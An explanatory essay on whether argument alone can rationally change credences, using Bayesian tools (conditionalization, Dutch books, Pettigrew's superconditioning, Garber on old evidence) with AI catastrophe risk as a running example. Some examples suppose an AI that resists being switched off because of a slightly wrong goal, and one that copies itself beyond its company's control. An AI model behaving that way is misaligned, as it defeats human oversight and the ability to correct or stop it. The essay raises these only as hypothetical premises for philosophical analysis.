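# Can argument alone rationally change how likely we think AI catastrophe is?

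## The puzzle of changing a credence without a new observation

AI existential risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People who think about this risk often estimate its probability, and they often revise their estimate after a conversation or an essay that taught them no new facts about any AI system. Whether such a revision can be rational is a question for Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how strongly people should believe things and when they should become more or less confident. The standard theory in that field has a clear rule for responding to new observations but, on its usual reading, does not allow people to change their confidence because of argument alone.

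### Credence, coherence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability, which require that none is negative and that, if exactly one of several possibilities must hold, the credences in them add up to 1. The best-known argument for coherence is based on betting, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example. A person has credence 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation, which add up to 1.05. If she will pay for bets in proportion to her credences, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the statement is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket wins, so she spends $105, collects $100 and loses $5 whether or not the statement is true.

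Coherence concerns credences at a single moment. Bayesians change credences over time by conditionalization, which means that after learning E, the new credence in H equals the old credence in H given E. Suppose Ana wonders on a Saturday whether her neighbour has gone away for the weekend. Her credence that he has is 0.2. If he has, her credence that his driveway is empty is 0.9 rather than 1, because he sometimes takes the train and leaves his car at home. If he hasn't, it is 0.25, because he may be out shopping. By multiplication, she gets a credence for each of the four combinations of whether he is away and whether the driveway is empty.

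| | Driveway empty | Car in driveway |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour away | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Neighbour at home | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Ana sees an empty driveway. She sets the right-hand column to zero, which leaves 0.18 and 0.20, and divides both by their sum, 0.38, so that the total is 1 again. Her new credence that he is away is 0.18/0.38, or about 0.47. In symbols, the new credence in H is Cr(H and E)/Cr(E), where Cr stands for her old credences. The two remaining possibilities keep their ratio of 9 to 10 because the empty driveway fits both and gives her no reason to favour either.

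Now suppose that Ana had made no new observation. Read literally, conditionalization does not cover that case, so she could move from 0.2 to 0.6 on a whim without violating it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bayesians usually close this gap by treating "no new evidence" as learning a trivial logical truth. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so learning it rules nothing out and leaves every credence unchanged. This prevents Ana from changing her credence on a whim, but it also prevents her from changing it through reasoning alone.

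That goes wrong when Ana, now at 0.47, mentions the empty driveway to her sister on the phone. Her sister points out that the neighbour's car is at the garage until Monday, as Ana herself had told her on Thursday. Ana remembers this but had not connected it with the empty driveway. With the car at the garage, the driveway would be empty whether or not the neighbour was away, so Ana goes back to 0.2 (assuming the repair has no bearing on his plans). That seems to be what she should do, yet she learned nothing new about her neighbour during the call.

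### What counts as a pure argument

The sister's remark is a pure argument, meaning reasoning that reports no fact the hearer did not already accept and that the hearer does not take on the speaker's authority. If Ana had not known about the garage, the remark would have given her new evidence, and she could have updated on it by conditionalization. If she had trusted her sister's judgement without following the reasoning, she would have been relying on testimony.

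Psychologists draw a similar distinction. In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, Lombrozo (2024) separates learning from observation, where new information comes in through the senses, from "learning by thinking", where it does not. Testimony counts as observation. An argument from another person is harder to classify, since Ana did hear something. Lombrozo meets the same difficulty in experiments on analogy. When researchers give people an analogy, what they learn comes partly from their own thinking and partly from the researchers' choice of analogy. A few studies come closer to isolating the thinking by giving everyone the analogy and prompting only some of them to use it. For the present question, it is enough that Ana could have reached the same conclusion by herself. Her sister's words directed her attention, but the justification for the change was reasoning that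 Ana could check against things she already knew. A rough test is whether the credence would have moved as far if the hearer had thought of the same reasoning on their own.

Real conversations rarely pass this test cleanly. Suppose Ana, whose credence in an AI existential catastrophe is 0.02, is talking with her friend Tom. He tells her that language models solve many more mathematical word problems when the prompt includes examples worked step by step. This is a reported fact that she had not known, and it makes her think such systems have more untapped ability than she had supposed. He adds that a researcher who has spent ten years on the subject puts the risk at one in ten, which is expert testimony.

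Then Tom reasons from things Ana already accepts. Companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals for long periods with little supervision. Nobody can write down exactly what they want such a system to do in every situation. A system that is switched off can make no further progress toward any goal. So a capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody had built any hostility into it. This part is, or could be, pure argument. Finally, Ana notices that Tom, who talks himself out of most worries, has not talked himself out of this one. This observation about Tom is some evidence that the argument is good, because good arguments are more likely than bad ones to convince someone like him. It would be evidence even if she had not heard the argument.

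By the end of the evening Ana is at 0.08, and she would have trouble saying how much of the rise came from the reasoning. She can conditionalize on the word problems, the researcher's number and Tom's worry, since each is a fact she learned over dinner, but she can't treat the reasoning about off switches the same way. She may also have accepted the step from "slightly wrong goal" to "reason to stop people" because Tom sounded sure of it, in which case she was relying on his testimony for part of the argument. If she had checked every step herself, Tom's credentials would have mattered much less to her, though still a little, because he may know of objections that never came up.

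### Three claims that cannot all be true

The puzzle consists of three claims, each of them plausible:

- Rational credences change only on new evidence.
- A pure argument supplies no new evidence.
- Pure arguments sometimes rationally change credences.

Anyone who accepts two of these claims has to reject the third. The restriction to new evidence is conditionalization on its usual reading, and it stops people from changing their credences on a whim. A pure argument supplies no evidence by definition, if evidence means facts that the hearer had not yet accepted. Ana's phone call suggests that pure arguments can still rationally change credences. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) gives a cleaner case. A first-year logic student who has just learned to use truth tables has to work out the status of Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p). The formula is true under every assignment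 of truth values to p and q, so a coherent reasoner gives it credence 1 from the start. The student starts out unsure and grows more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. Pettigrew sees nothing irrational in this at any stage, and that seems right.

Philosophers had already faced a version of this problem that doesn't involve probabilities. Nuñez Hernández (2024) discusses the "paradox of inference", which Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel set out in 1934. If the conclusion of a valid deduction is already contained in the premises, it is unclear how anyone could learn something by deducing it. Nuñez Hernández answers by separating implication, which is a relation between statements, from deductive reasoning, which is a mental process that can produce new knowledge. D'Agostino and Floridi, in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, point out that in first-order logic, the standard logic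 of "all" and "some", no mechanical procedure can settle in every case whether a statement is a logical truth. It would therefore be odd to say that someone who holds all the premises already has the information in a conclusion, since they have no general way of telling how long to search for a proof or whether one exists.

The first claim we could give up is that rational credences change only on new evidence. Conditionalization would then be one legitimate way to change one's mind among others. Jeffrey (1983), in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, sets two conditions for using it: you must now fully believe the proposition you condition on, and its relevance to every other proposition must be the same after the update as before. He is discussing fresh evidence that fits no proposition the person already had credences about, but Ana's phone call also fails the relevance condition. Before the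 call, an empty driveway took her from 0.2 to 0.47, and after it the same driveway made no difference. The problem with giving up the claim is that the ban on changes without evidence also ruled out whims, so anyone who drops it needs another way to explain why Ana's change was acceptable and a whim is not.

A milder version applies the ban only to finished reasoning. Staffel's *Unfinished Business* (2025) proposes that people who are still deliberating hold "transitional attitudes" towards the possible answers, and that these attitudes have different rationality conditions from conclusions. The logic student halfway down the truth table fits this description well. It is less obvious whether the proposal would help Ana with AI risk, since hardly anyone ever finishes reasoning about that subject.

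A pure argument might instead supply evidence, because someone who discovers that one thing follows from another has learned something and can conditionalize on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that a calculation seems only to clarify how one's existing evidence bears on a theory, without adding to that evidence. The reply is to restate the rule of conditionalization in terms of what a person learns, since people plainly do learn things from derivations. Pettigrew develops a view of this sort, on which deducing and seeing are different processes that both rule out possibilities the person had left open. The difficulty is that the person must have been less than certain of a logical truth beforehand, while standard coherence requires certainty in all logical truths (an idealization called logical omniscience).

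The remaining option is to deny that a pure argument ever rationally changes a credence. On this view, Ana was correcting a lapse when she returned to 0.2. She already knew about the garage when she looked out of the window, so a perfect reasoner would have stayed at 0.2 throughout. The position is consistent, and some philosophers accept logical omniscience, at least as a standard for ideal reasoners. But everyone has lapses, and the standard gives people little help in deciding what credence to hold once they notice one. *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Garber, 1983) also describes the Bayesian framework as partly a formalization of reasoning that people already do intuitively. By that standard, a verdict against the logic student counts against the theory.

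Experiments give some reason to think that reconsidering improves people's beliefs. In one that Lombrozo reviews, people were less likely to endorse a mistaken theory of how objects move after thought experiments brought out their conflicting intuitions about force and motion. In another, participants judged arguments without knowing that some were their own from earlier in the study. They rejected their own invalid reasoning about two-thirds of the time, and more often than they rejected their own valid reasoning, which suggests some ability to spot their own errors, though not a reliable one. Lombrozo also points out that anyone's beliefs have endless implications, so a mind with limited time and memory has to draw them as needed. It therefore seems odd to call it a lapse when someone hasn't drawn them all in advance.

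Arguments can supply different things, so one answer may not cover every argument. An argument can reveal a logical relation, as when the student finds that a formula is true in every row of a truth table. It can also show that a known fact, or "old evidence", is relevant, as when Einstein worked out in 1915 that general relativity entails a peculiarity of Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. Or it can make someone aware of a new possibility, which philosophers call awareness growth, as when a physics student first hears that Newton's theory of gravity has a rival. Tom's reasoning about off switches might have done any of these for Ana, depending on what she had thought about before dinner.

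### An outcome that nobody has observed

Ana based her credence of 0.25 in an empty driveway on years of Saturdays. We have no such record for an AI existential catastrophe, because none has ever happened, and if one caused extinction, nobody would be left to record it. Observations of how present AI systems behave and how fast they improve do matter, but getting from them to a credence in catastrophe requires reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. If pure argument can never rationally change a credence, then much of what has made people more or less worried should have had no effect on them. But if it can, someone who hears a sound new argument and keeps the same credence because "nothing has happened" is making a mistake.

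The dispute over "take-off", the speed at which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is a case of opinion shifting in response to argument. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, it would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident of a fast take-off, since the arguments for one had significant gaps and their proponents had not yet dealt with many possible counterarguments. Part of the evidence is that a number of people became significantly more sympathetic to a slow take-off after writers published arguments for it. The writers' reputations and changes in AI during those years may also have influenced them. But if the arguments were even partly responsible, the people who were confident in the 2000s had been relying on a debate in which one side had barely been written down.

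## What coherence asks of a reasoner who has not worked everything out

An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Once someone notices that an argument is valid, coherence limits the credences they can hold together in its premises and conclusion, and these limits are easy to calculate.

### The lowest credence a conclusion can have

Suppose Ana has opinions about three statements that she has never compared. She gives credence 0.9 to "some company will build an AI system that can copy itself onto computers outside the company's control". She gives 0.9 to "if a company builds such a system, some company will spend a year trying to switch off one of its systems and fail". She gives only 0.1 to "some company will spend a year trying to switch off one of its systems and fail". Tom now points out that the third statement follows from the first two.

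If the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false as well. So Ana's credence that the conclusion is false can be no higher than her credence that at least one premise is false. That credence can be no higher than 0.1 + 0.1, the sum of her credences that each premise is false. This leaves at least 0.8 for the conclusion. If u(X) stands for the improbability of X, which is 1 minus the credence in X, then every valid argument with premises P₁ to Pₙ and conclusion C obeys

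u(C) ≤ u(P₁) + … + u(Pₙ).

Eva and Hartmann (2018), in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, credit this rule to the philosopher Ernest Adams.

Ana's credence in the conclusion is 0.7 below the minimum, and she could lose money because of it. Given her credences, it is fair to pay $90 for each of two tickets, one for each premise, that pay $100 if that premise is true. It is also fair to sell for $10 a ticket that requires her to pay $100 if the conclusion is true. After these trades, she has spent a net $170. If the conclusion is true, she collects at most $200 on the premises and pays out $100. If it is false, at least one premise is false too, so she collects at most $100 and pays out nothing. She gets back no more than $100 in either case, so she loses at least $70.

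The rule becomes weaker as arguments get longer. With five premises at 0.9, it requires a credence of at least 0.5 in the conclusion, and with ten it requires nothing at all. So someone can find every premise of a ten-premise argument quite likely, see that the argument is valid, and still coherently give the conclusion a very low credence. The rule also sets no maximum, because a conclusion can be true for reasons that have nothing to do with the argument.

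### Raising the conclusion or lowering the premises

Ana can restore coherence by raising her probability for the conclusion to 0.8. She can also leave it at 0.1 and lower her probability for one premise to 0.2, or for both premises to 0.55. Coherence does not favour any of these repairs, because validity rules out only the combination of true premises and a false conclusion. Someone who is sure that companies will always manage to switch their systems off can treat Tom's argument as a reason to think that one of his premises is false.

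Sometimes it is obvious which statement to give up. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly more than half, which surprises most people. This follows by arithmetic from the premises that birthdays are independent and spread about evenly over the year. Anyone who works through the calculation should raise their credence in the conclusion, because their doubt came from a quick guess. But if a schoolchild shows them a "proof" that 1 equals 2, they should reject one of the steps even before they find the hidden division by zero. The cases differ in how well supported each credence was beforehand, and we can't tell this from the numbers alone. Ana's 0.1 might rest on a long study of how companies handle failures, or on a vague feeling that someone could always switch the AI off.

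A more mechanical approach is to make the smallest change that restores coherence. This requires a measure of the distance between two sets of credences, and *A little more on aggregating incoherent credences* (2017) sets out two. One is the sum of the squared differences between old and new credences. By this measure, the smallest change spreads the 0.7 evenly, moving each of Ana's three credences by about 0.23. Her credence in each premise falls to 0.67 and her credence in the conclusion rises to 0.33, giving a sum of 0.16. Moving one credence by the whole 0.7 would give 0.49.

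The other measure is the generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence, which depends on ratios as well as differences. For old credences c and new credences c*, it is the sum of c* log(c*/c) − c* + c over all the statements. It is not symmetric, so swapping the old and new credences in the formula can change which repair is smallest. These are the results for Ana's case.

| Measure to minimise | Each premise | Conclusion |
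|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Kullback-Leibler, as above | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Kullback-Leibler, old and new swapped | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Kullback-Leibler, as above, with the three negations added to the list | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The last row is awkward for the proposal. Listing Ana's credences in the negations (0.1, 0.1 and 0.9) doubles her credence in the conclusion, even though anyone could have worked them out from the original three.

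Minimising squared differences also ignores how well supported each credence was. Suppose someone gives 0.99 to each premise of the birthday argument and 0.1 to its conclusion. The smallest change would lower their credence in each premise to about 0.70 and raise their credence in the conclusion to about 0.39. They would then seriously doubt arithmetic they could easily check.

Eva and Hartmann, whose slogan is "argumentation is learning", use a smallest-change rule for a slightly different task. Their hearer begins with coherent credences and learns the premises from some source. Each premise sets a condition on the new credences. Learning A for certain requires a new credence of 1 in A, and learning "if A then B" for certain requires a new credence of 1 in B given A. Among the credences that satisfy these conditions, the hearer adopts those with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence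 from the old ones. When the premise is a plain statement learned for certain, this gives the same result as conditionalization.

They prefer this method because conditionalization handles "if" statements badly. In one of their examples, you know that gold is in exactly one of four regions, and you give each region a probability of 1/4. Someone tells you that, if the gold is in the west, the probability that it is in the south-west is 1/2. You already thought so, so your credences shouldn't change. But if you treat the "if" statement as "the gold is not in the west, or it is in the south-west", you had given that statement a probability of 3/4, and lowering it to 1/2 would double your credence that the gold is in the north-west.

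Eva and Hartmann acknowledge that more than one measure of distance meets their requirements, that different measures can give different new credences, and that the choice between them is partly an empirical question about how people reason. In one comparison they report, a rival model in which people also respond directly to an argument's form fitted the data somewhat better than the Kullback-Leibler version (0.86 against about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect fit).

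Their method has a stranger result when the hearer only partly believes the "if" premise. Suppose Ana thinks the probability that the roads are icy is 0.1. She thinks Tom will arrive on time with probability 0.2 if they are icy and 0.8 if they aren't, so her overall probability that he will be on time is 0.74. She then learns that the roads are icy. A friend tells her that if they are icy Tom will be on time, because he has winter tyres. She half trusts the friend, so she raises her probability that Tom will be on time if the roads are icy from 0.2 to 0.4. She is now more confident in both premises of a valid argument that Tom will be on time, but her credence in the conclusion has fallen from 0.74 to 0.4. Adams's rule still holds, because it applies to the "if" premise understood as "the roads are not icy or Tom is on time", and her credence in that has also fallen, from 0.92 to 0.4.

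The method also has trouble with pure arguments, because it assumes that hearers have learned the premises and so should become more confident in them. In an experiment that Eva and Hartmann cite, people were more willing to draw conclusions from "if Bill has typhoid then he will make a quick recovery" when it came from a professor of medicine than when it came from a first-year medical student. Those people were responding to testimony, but Tom gave Ana no new reason to believe either of his premises. He only pointed out how they bear on something else she believed, so she still has the choice she had before.

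### Why certainty in logical truths seems compulsory

A logically omniscient reasoner would never face this choice. She would already be certain that if both of Tom's premises are true, so is his conclusion. Her other credences would already fit with that certainty, so Tom's remark would not change any of them.

Conditionalization also assumes that the starting probabilities are coherent. Suppose someone gives 0.3 to "wind and rain", 0.3 to "wind and no rain" and, incoherently, 0.8 to "wind". On learning that it is windy, they divide each 0.3 by 0.8 and get 0.375 for rain and 0.375 for no rain, which add up to 0.75 instead of 1.

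The usual reason for requiring certainty in logical truths is a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the recipe, which works like this for the logic student who is at 0.7 on Peirce's law:

1. Her credence makes $70 a fair price, to her, for a ticket worth $100 if Peirce's law is true. She should be as willing to sell such a ticket as to buy one.
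2. A bookmaker buys one from her for $70.
3. Peirce's law is true whatever the world is like, so she has to pay the bookmaker $100.
4. She has lost $30. At any credence below 1 she would have lost the difference between her price and $100.

She avoids a sure loss only if her credence is 1. By a companion theorem, someone who obeys the laws of probability cannot suffer a sure loss from any finite set of such bets, at least if "sure loss" and the laws are suitably defined.

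The bet is hypothetical, and the sure loss is supposed to reveal a fault in the student's credences. It is less clear that the fault is hers when the statement is a complicated logical truth such as Peirce's law, because the bookmaker can only exploit her if he knows that the law is true, and he may find that as hard to work out as she does. She faces no "sure loss" if that means a loss she could foresee. If it means one that some mechanical procedure could always identify, the argument no longer covers every logical truth, because no such procedure exists. The philosopher Alan Hájek has also pointed out that she is sure to gain $30 if the bookmaker sells her the ticket instead of buying it. His remedy is to assume that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones.

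Betting can even reward the less reasonable degree of confidence. Suppose someone must quote odds on a formula that she knows is either a logical truth or a contradiction, but she has no idea which. If she quotes 0.5, she is certain to lose to a well-informed opponent. If she picks 0 or 1 at random, she might be right and lose nothing. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, 0.5 seems more reasonable because it reflects how little she knows.

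### Savage's digit of pi and Hacking's reply

The statistician Leonard Savage saw a related problem with requiring certainty about mathematical truths. Suppose someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. The definition of π determines that digit, so to comply fully with the theory, they would have to compute it first. Savage thought this would be wasteful if the computing cost more than the prize.

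Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, starts from this problem. Hacking argues that a sure loss counts against a reasoner only if she would lose in all of her "personal possibilities", the possibilities she has not yet ruled out. Suppose the digit is in fact 3, and Ana, who hasn't computed it, pays $10 for a ticket worth $100 if it is 7. She will lose in every logically possible world, since the digit is 3 in all of them. But she hasn't ruled out 7, and she would win if the digit were 7, so this loss doesn't count against her.

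This still constrains Ana. Suppose she gives each of the ten digits a credence of 0.15. She would then pay $15 for each of ten tickets, one per digit, where a ticket pays $100 if its digit is correct. She would spend $150 to collect $100, losing $50 whichever digit it is, and she can see this without computing the digit.

Pettigrew, who supplied the example of Peirce's law, defends the change by asking which possibilities bear on whether a choice is rational. If only the actual world counted, every unlucky bet would be irrational. Adding every situation that is possible given the real identities of people and things still leaves out too much. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, but a person who has never learned this can reasonably allow for a situation in which only one of them was a pupil of the activist Ella Baker. Pettigrew argues that the same applies to logic. He takes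 being rational to mean doing as well as you can with limited resources, judged from where you stand, so someone who hasn't reasoned far enough to rule out an impossibility still has to allow for it.

He makes the same change to a second argument for coherence, which concerns accuracy instead of money. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, so lower scores are better. The student who gives 0.7 to Peirce's law scores 0.09, while certainty would have scored 0. Peirce's law is true in every logically possible world, so certainty scores better in all of them, and her credence is irrational by the usual version of the argument. But she has not ruled out that the formula is false, and if it were, certainty would have scored 1 and her 0.7 only 0.49.

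Before Tom spoke, Ana thought each premise was probably true and the conclusion probably false. The table compares her total inaccuracy over the three statements with that of the compromise based on the squared measure.

| Statements on which she leans the wrong way | Premises 0.9, conclusion 0.1 | Premises 0.67, conclusion 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| One | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Two | 1.63 | 1.00 |
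| Three | 2.43 | 1.33 |

Her original credences are more accurate than the compromise only in the top row, where both premises are true and the conclusion is false. As long as she considered that row possible, her credences passed this test. Once she sees that the argument is valid, she can rule that row out, and the compromise is more accurate in every remaining row.

### How to update when an argument rules something out

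Coherence limits which credences Ana can have after she learns something, but it doesn't determine how she should revise her old ones. Pettigrew thinks deduction rules out possibilities just as observation does, so he gives the same kind of updating rule for observation and for logical learning, the discovery that one statement follows from or conflicts with others.

Sometimes a person already has a credence in what they learn, as when the student has a view on Peirce's law and a tutor tells her that it is true. She can then conditionalize. Daniel Garber's model, in which people have credences in statements such as "this theory entails that fact", also works this way. But a person can also learn something that wasn't among the statements they had credences in. Pettigrew imagines someone with credences in A, B and C who hasn't noticed that C is the statement "A or B". All eight combinations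 of true and false are open to her, so any credences between 0 and 1 are rational, even if she gives C less credence than A. When she notices that C means "A or B", four of the combinations are ruled out. Her credence in C must then be at least as high as her credence in A and her credence in B, and no higher than their sum.

For such cases he uses a rule called superconditioning. The reasoner divides her credence among the open combinations in a way that fits the credences she already has. She then deletes the combinations she has ruled out and scales up the rest until they add up to 1. In his example, she gives 1/4 to A, 2/3 to B and 3/4 to "A or B". The only division that fits is 2/12 for both A and B, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. She then works out that A and B can't both be true. Deleting the 2/12 and scaling up the rest gives her credences of 0.1 in A, 0.6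 in B and 0.7 in "A or B". Anyone who plans to update in a way that doesn't fit this rule is vulnerable to a set of bets, some placed before the learning and some after, that together lose money in every possibility they had left open.

The same rule settles much of what coherence left open for Ana. She gave each premise a 0.1 probability of being false and the conclusion a 0.1 probability of being true, so the combination of true premises and a false conclusion must have had a probability of at least 0.7. If it had exactly 0.7, deleting it takes each premise to 0.67 and the conclusion to 0.33, the same numbers that the smallest squared change gives. If it had 0.8, all three statements end up at 0.5. Deleting this combination always makes the conclusion more probable and any premise she wasn't certain of less probable, so on this approach Ana has to raise her conclusion above 0.1 and lower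 both premises below 0.9.

It also gives the right results for the birthday problem. A person who is almost certain of the premises will hardly lower their confidence in them, and will mostly change their confidence in the conclusion instead. A person who is certain of every premise in the proof that 1 equals 2, and also certain that 1 is not 2, would have to delete the only possibility they have left, which is a good sign that they should look for a mistake in the proof.

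We can't tell from Ana's three credences whether she gave the deleted combination 0.7 or 0.8. She may never have thought about it, in which case several updates are equally acceptable. Deleting one combination also captures only part of what "the premises entail the conclusion" means. If Ana had already had a credence in that statement, as people do in Garber's model, learning that it was true could have changed her other credences differently.

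Still, the account helps with the problem of whims. Ana can't raise her credence that a neighbour is absent from 0.2 to 0.6 just because she feels like it, since she has ruled nothing out. She can change her credences after an argument only to the extent that it rules out a possibility she had been allowing for.

### What thinking is worth

An obvious objection is that this standard excuses too much. If people are judged only by the possibilities they have ruled out, someone who never thinks can never be at fault. A student who refuses to draw up a single truth table would be as rational as one who works through the whole textbook, and a person who avoids every argument about AI risk could rationally keep whatever credence they started with.

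Pettigrew's answer, which Hacking had already suggested, uses a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose you have to make a decision on Wednesday and can get some information on Tuesday for free. Good proved that, judged by your credences on Monday, you should expect to decide at least as well with the information as without it, since you can still choose what you would have chosen anyway. If there is some chance that the information will change your choice, you should expect to decide better. The theorem assumes that you will conditionalize on the information and then choose whatever looks best.

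Logical information takes time and effort to get, but it is worth getting whenever the expected improvement to your decision outweighs that effort. Suppose someone offers Ana a bet on Savage's digit that costs $1.50 and pays $10 if the digit is 7. At a credence of 0.1 the bet is worth $1 to her, so she declines and makes nothing. If she computes the digit first, there is a 0.1 chance that she finds it is 7, buys the bet and makes $8.50. Otherwise she declines as before. Computing the digit is therefore worth up to $0.85 to her on average. If it would take an hour of her evening, she does better to decline the bet without computing the digit.

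How much the calculation is worth depends on the bet. If the bet cost $0.80, she would buy it without computing the digit and expect to make $0.20. Computing the digit first would save her the $0.80 nine times out of ten, raising her expected gain to $0.92, so the calculation is worth up to $0.72. If the bet cost $12, she would decline it whatever the digit was, so the calculation would be worth nothing. If the original bet were a million times larger, she should be willing to spend up to $850,000 on the calculation, assuming she could afford the bet and cared about each dollar equally.

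So lazy people can still be at fault, when the benefit they should have expected from the reasoning outweighs the time and effort it would have taken. This fits how people judge each other. A competent adult who doubts that "neither A nor B" implies "not A" has little excuse, because seeing it takes only a moment. Pettigrew says that he would be irrational to doubt de Morgan's laws, standard rules for combining "not" with "and" and "or", because he has taught them for years. A first-year student might not be irrational to doubt them, because working through the proof would take the student much more effort. The same reasoning explains why logical omniscience looked attractive as an ideal. A being that could reason instantly and without effort should find out every logical truth, though it would still need time and effort to make observations.

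The answer is less helpful to people whose curiosity has no practical purpose. Pettigrew notes that, by a version of Good's theorem, you should also expect learning to make your credences more accurate. In the case of the digit, Ana's expected inaccuracy is 0.09 at a credence of 0.1 and would fall to 0 once she computes the digit. But the theorem does not help her decide how much effort that improvement is worth.

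It is also hard to say when someone has ruled a possibility out. Pettigrew claims that you can't rule one out without realising it, and that ruling it out and adjusting your credences are separate processes, so one can happen without the other. If hearing about the garage on Thursday was enough for Ana to rule out her neighbour's car being in his driveway on Saturday, then she was incoherent when her credence moved to 0.47 in response to the empty driveway. If she still had to make the connection, she was coherent but had neglected a piece of reasoning that would have taken almost no effort. These are different faults, and it isn't obvious what fact about Ana would settle which one she committed.

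The value of thinking about AI risk depends largely on what a person could do with the answer. Someone who will act the same way whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 0.02 or 0.2 has little practical reason to spend a weekend on the arguments, whereas an official choosing between two shutdown rules may gain a great deal from doing so. But the official's credences may fit several ways of dividing probability among the open possibilities, and the expected gain from thinking can vary with the division. Pettigrew says that reasoning is compulsory only if it would be worth the effort on every division that fits. For a person with few and scattered opinions about AI, there will often be a division on which it isn't worth the effort, so that person may escape the criticism that a better-informed person would deserve for not reasoning.

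## When an argument shows that a known fact is evidence

Updating by ruling out possibilities gives an odd result when an argument connects a hypothesis to a fact the hearer already knows. Suppose Ana is certain of some fact E and then learns that a hypothesis H entails it. She should now rule out the possibility that H is true and E is false, but she already did that when she learned E. Her credence in H therefore stays the same, which does not seem to be how scientists reason.

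### Mercury's orbit and Glymour's problem

The standard example is the orbit of Mercury. The planet's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, shifts slowly, and in 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier recognised that Newton's theory of gravity could not fully explain the shift. In 1915 Einstein derived the observed shift from general relativity, and he and other physicists became more confident in the theory, although the observation was more than fifty years old.

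The philosopher Clark Glymour used cases like this to argue against Bayesianism in his book *Theory and Evidence* (1980). The passage that Garber quotes also mentions Copernicus, who argued from observations made over thousands of years, and Newton, who argued for universal gravitation from Kepler's laws. In Glymour's derivation, P stands for a person's credences just before the argument.

1. The person already knows E, so P(E) = 1.
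2. The possibilities in which E is false have no credence, so P(H and E) = P(H).
3. By definition, P(H|E) = P(H and E)/P(E), which is P(H)/1, or P(H).

Conditionalizing on E therefore doesn't change the probability of H. If the person slightly doubts E, the probability of H can change, but Jeffrey proves that the change must be smaller than the doubt, so someone who gives Mercury's shift a probability of 0.99 could raise their probability for general relativity only by less than 0.01.

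Garber separates two questions. The first is why physicists today still count Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity, even though thinking about it again makes none of them more confident. The second is how Einstein's confidence in the theory could rise in 1915. This second question also applies to anyone who changes their mind because of argument alone.

Scientists can take centuries to see that a theory explains a known fact. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, notes that Aristarchus proposed a Sun-centred system eighteen centuries before Copernicus showed that such a system explains why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. A defender of logical omniscience could say that Copernicus, like Einstein, was only correcting a lapse. But if successful scientists fall this far short of the ideal, it is hard to insist that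 the ideal describes the only rational way to do science.

### Learning that a theory entails a fact

Garber's solution is that Einstein learned in 1915 that general relativity entails the shift, and could conditionalize on that fact. This means giving up logical omniscience. Garber keeps coherence but, in the spirit of Hacking, judges it by the possibilities open in the problem at hand, which can include "H does not entail E". He compares a Bayesian model to a pocket calculator set up for one problem, rather than to a robot that stores every statement in science. The user enters "H entails E" as a single statement with no internal structure, and can give it any credence. The only special condition is that anyone certain of both H and "H entails E" must also be certain of E.

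Suppose a physicist is certain of E and gives H a credence of 0.2. She hasn't worked out whether H entails E. Her credence that it does is 0.6 conditional on H being true and 0.2 conditional on H being false. Multiplying gives her the following credences.

| | H entails E | H does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| H is false | 0.16 | 0.64 |

She does the calculation and finds that H entails E. She deletes the right-hand column and divides 0.12 by 0.28, so her credence in H rises from 0.2 to about 0.43, even though she has learned nothing new about Mercury. If she had found that H does not entail E, her credence would have fallen to 0.08/0.72, or about 0.11.

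Garber proves that coherent credences of this kind exist in all but a few special cases. But his model also permits credences on which the same discovery lowers the physicist's credence in H or leaves it unchanged. The discovery raises her credence only if she thinks the entailment is more likely when H is true than when it is false. If she put those two probabilities at 0.6 and 0.5 instead of 0.6 and 0.2, her credence in H would end at 0.23, and if she put them at 0.2 and 0.6, it would end at 0.08.

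The last case can be reasonable. Jeffrey imagines a theory of acupuncture that turns out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, an effect of gravity on light. This should make us more suspicious of the theory, because it probably contradicts itself and therefore implies everything. So any solution has to explain where numbers like 0.6 and 0.2 come from. Garber admits that he could not find an illuminating general description of the cases in which the first number is larger.

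### Where the two numbers come from

Jeffrey's answer, which he worked out with several colleagues, starts with the example of Newton and the tides. Jeffrey suspects that Newton formulated his theory of gravity without knowing the detailed facts about the tides, but expected it to imply the truth about them, whatever that was. A true theory cannot imply anything false, so if Newton's theory was true and implied something definite about the tides, that implication had to be true, whereas a false theory could easily have implied something false about them.

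This reasoning can produce the physicist's numbers. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.6 chance that H gives a definite figure for Mercury's shift, whether or not H is true. If H is true, any figure it gives must be right, so the chance that H entails the observed shift is 0.6. If H is false, and a figure derived from it would be right one time in three, the chance is a third of 0.6, or 0.2.

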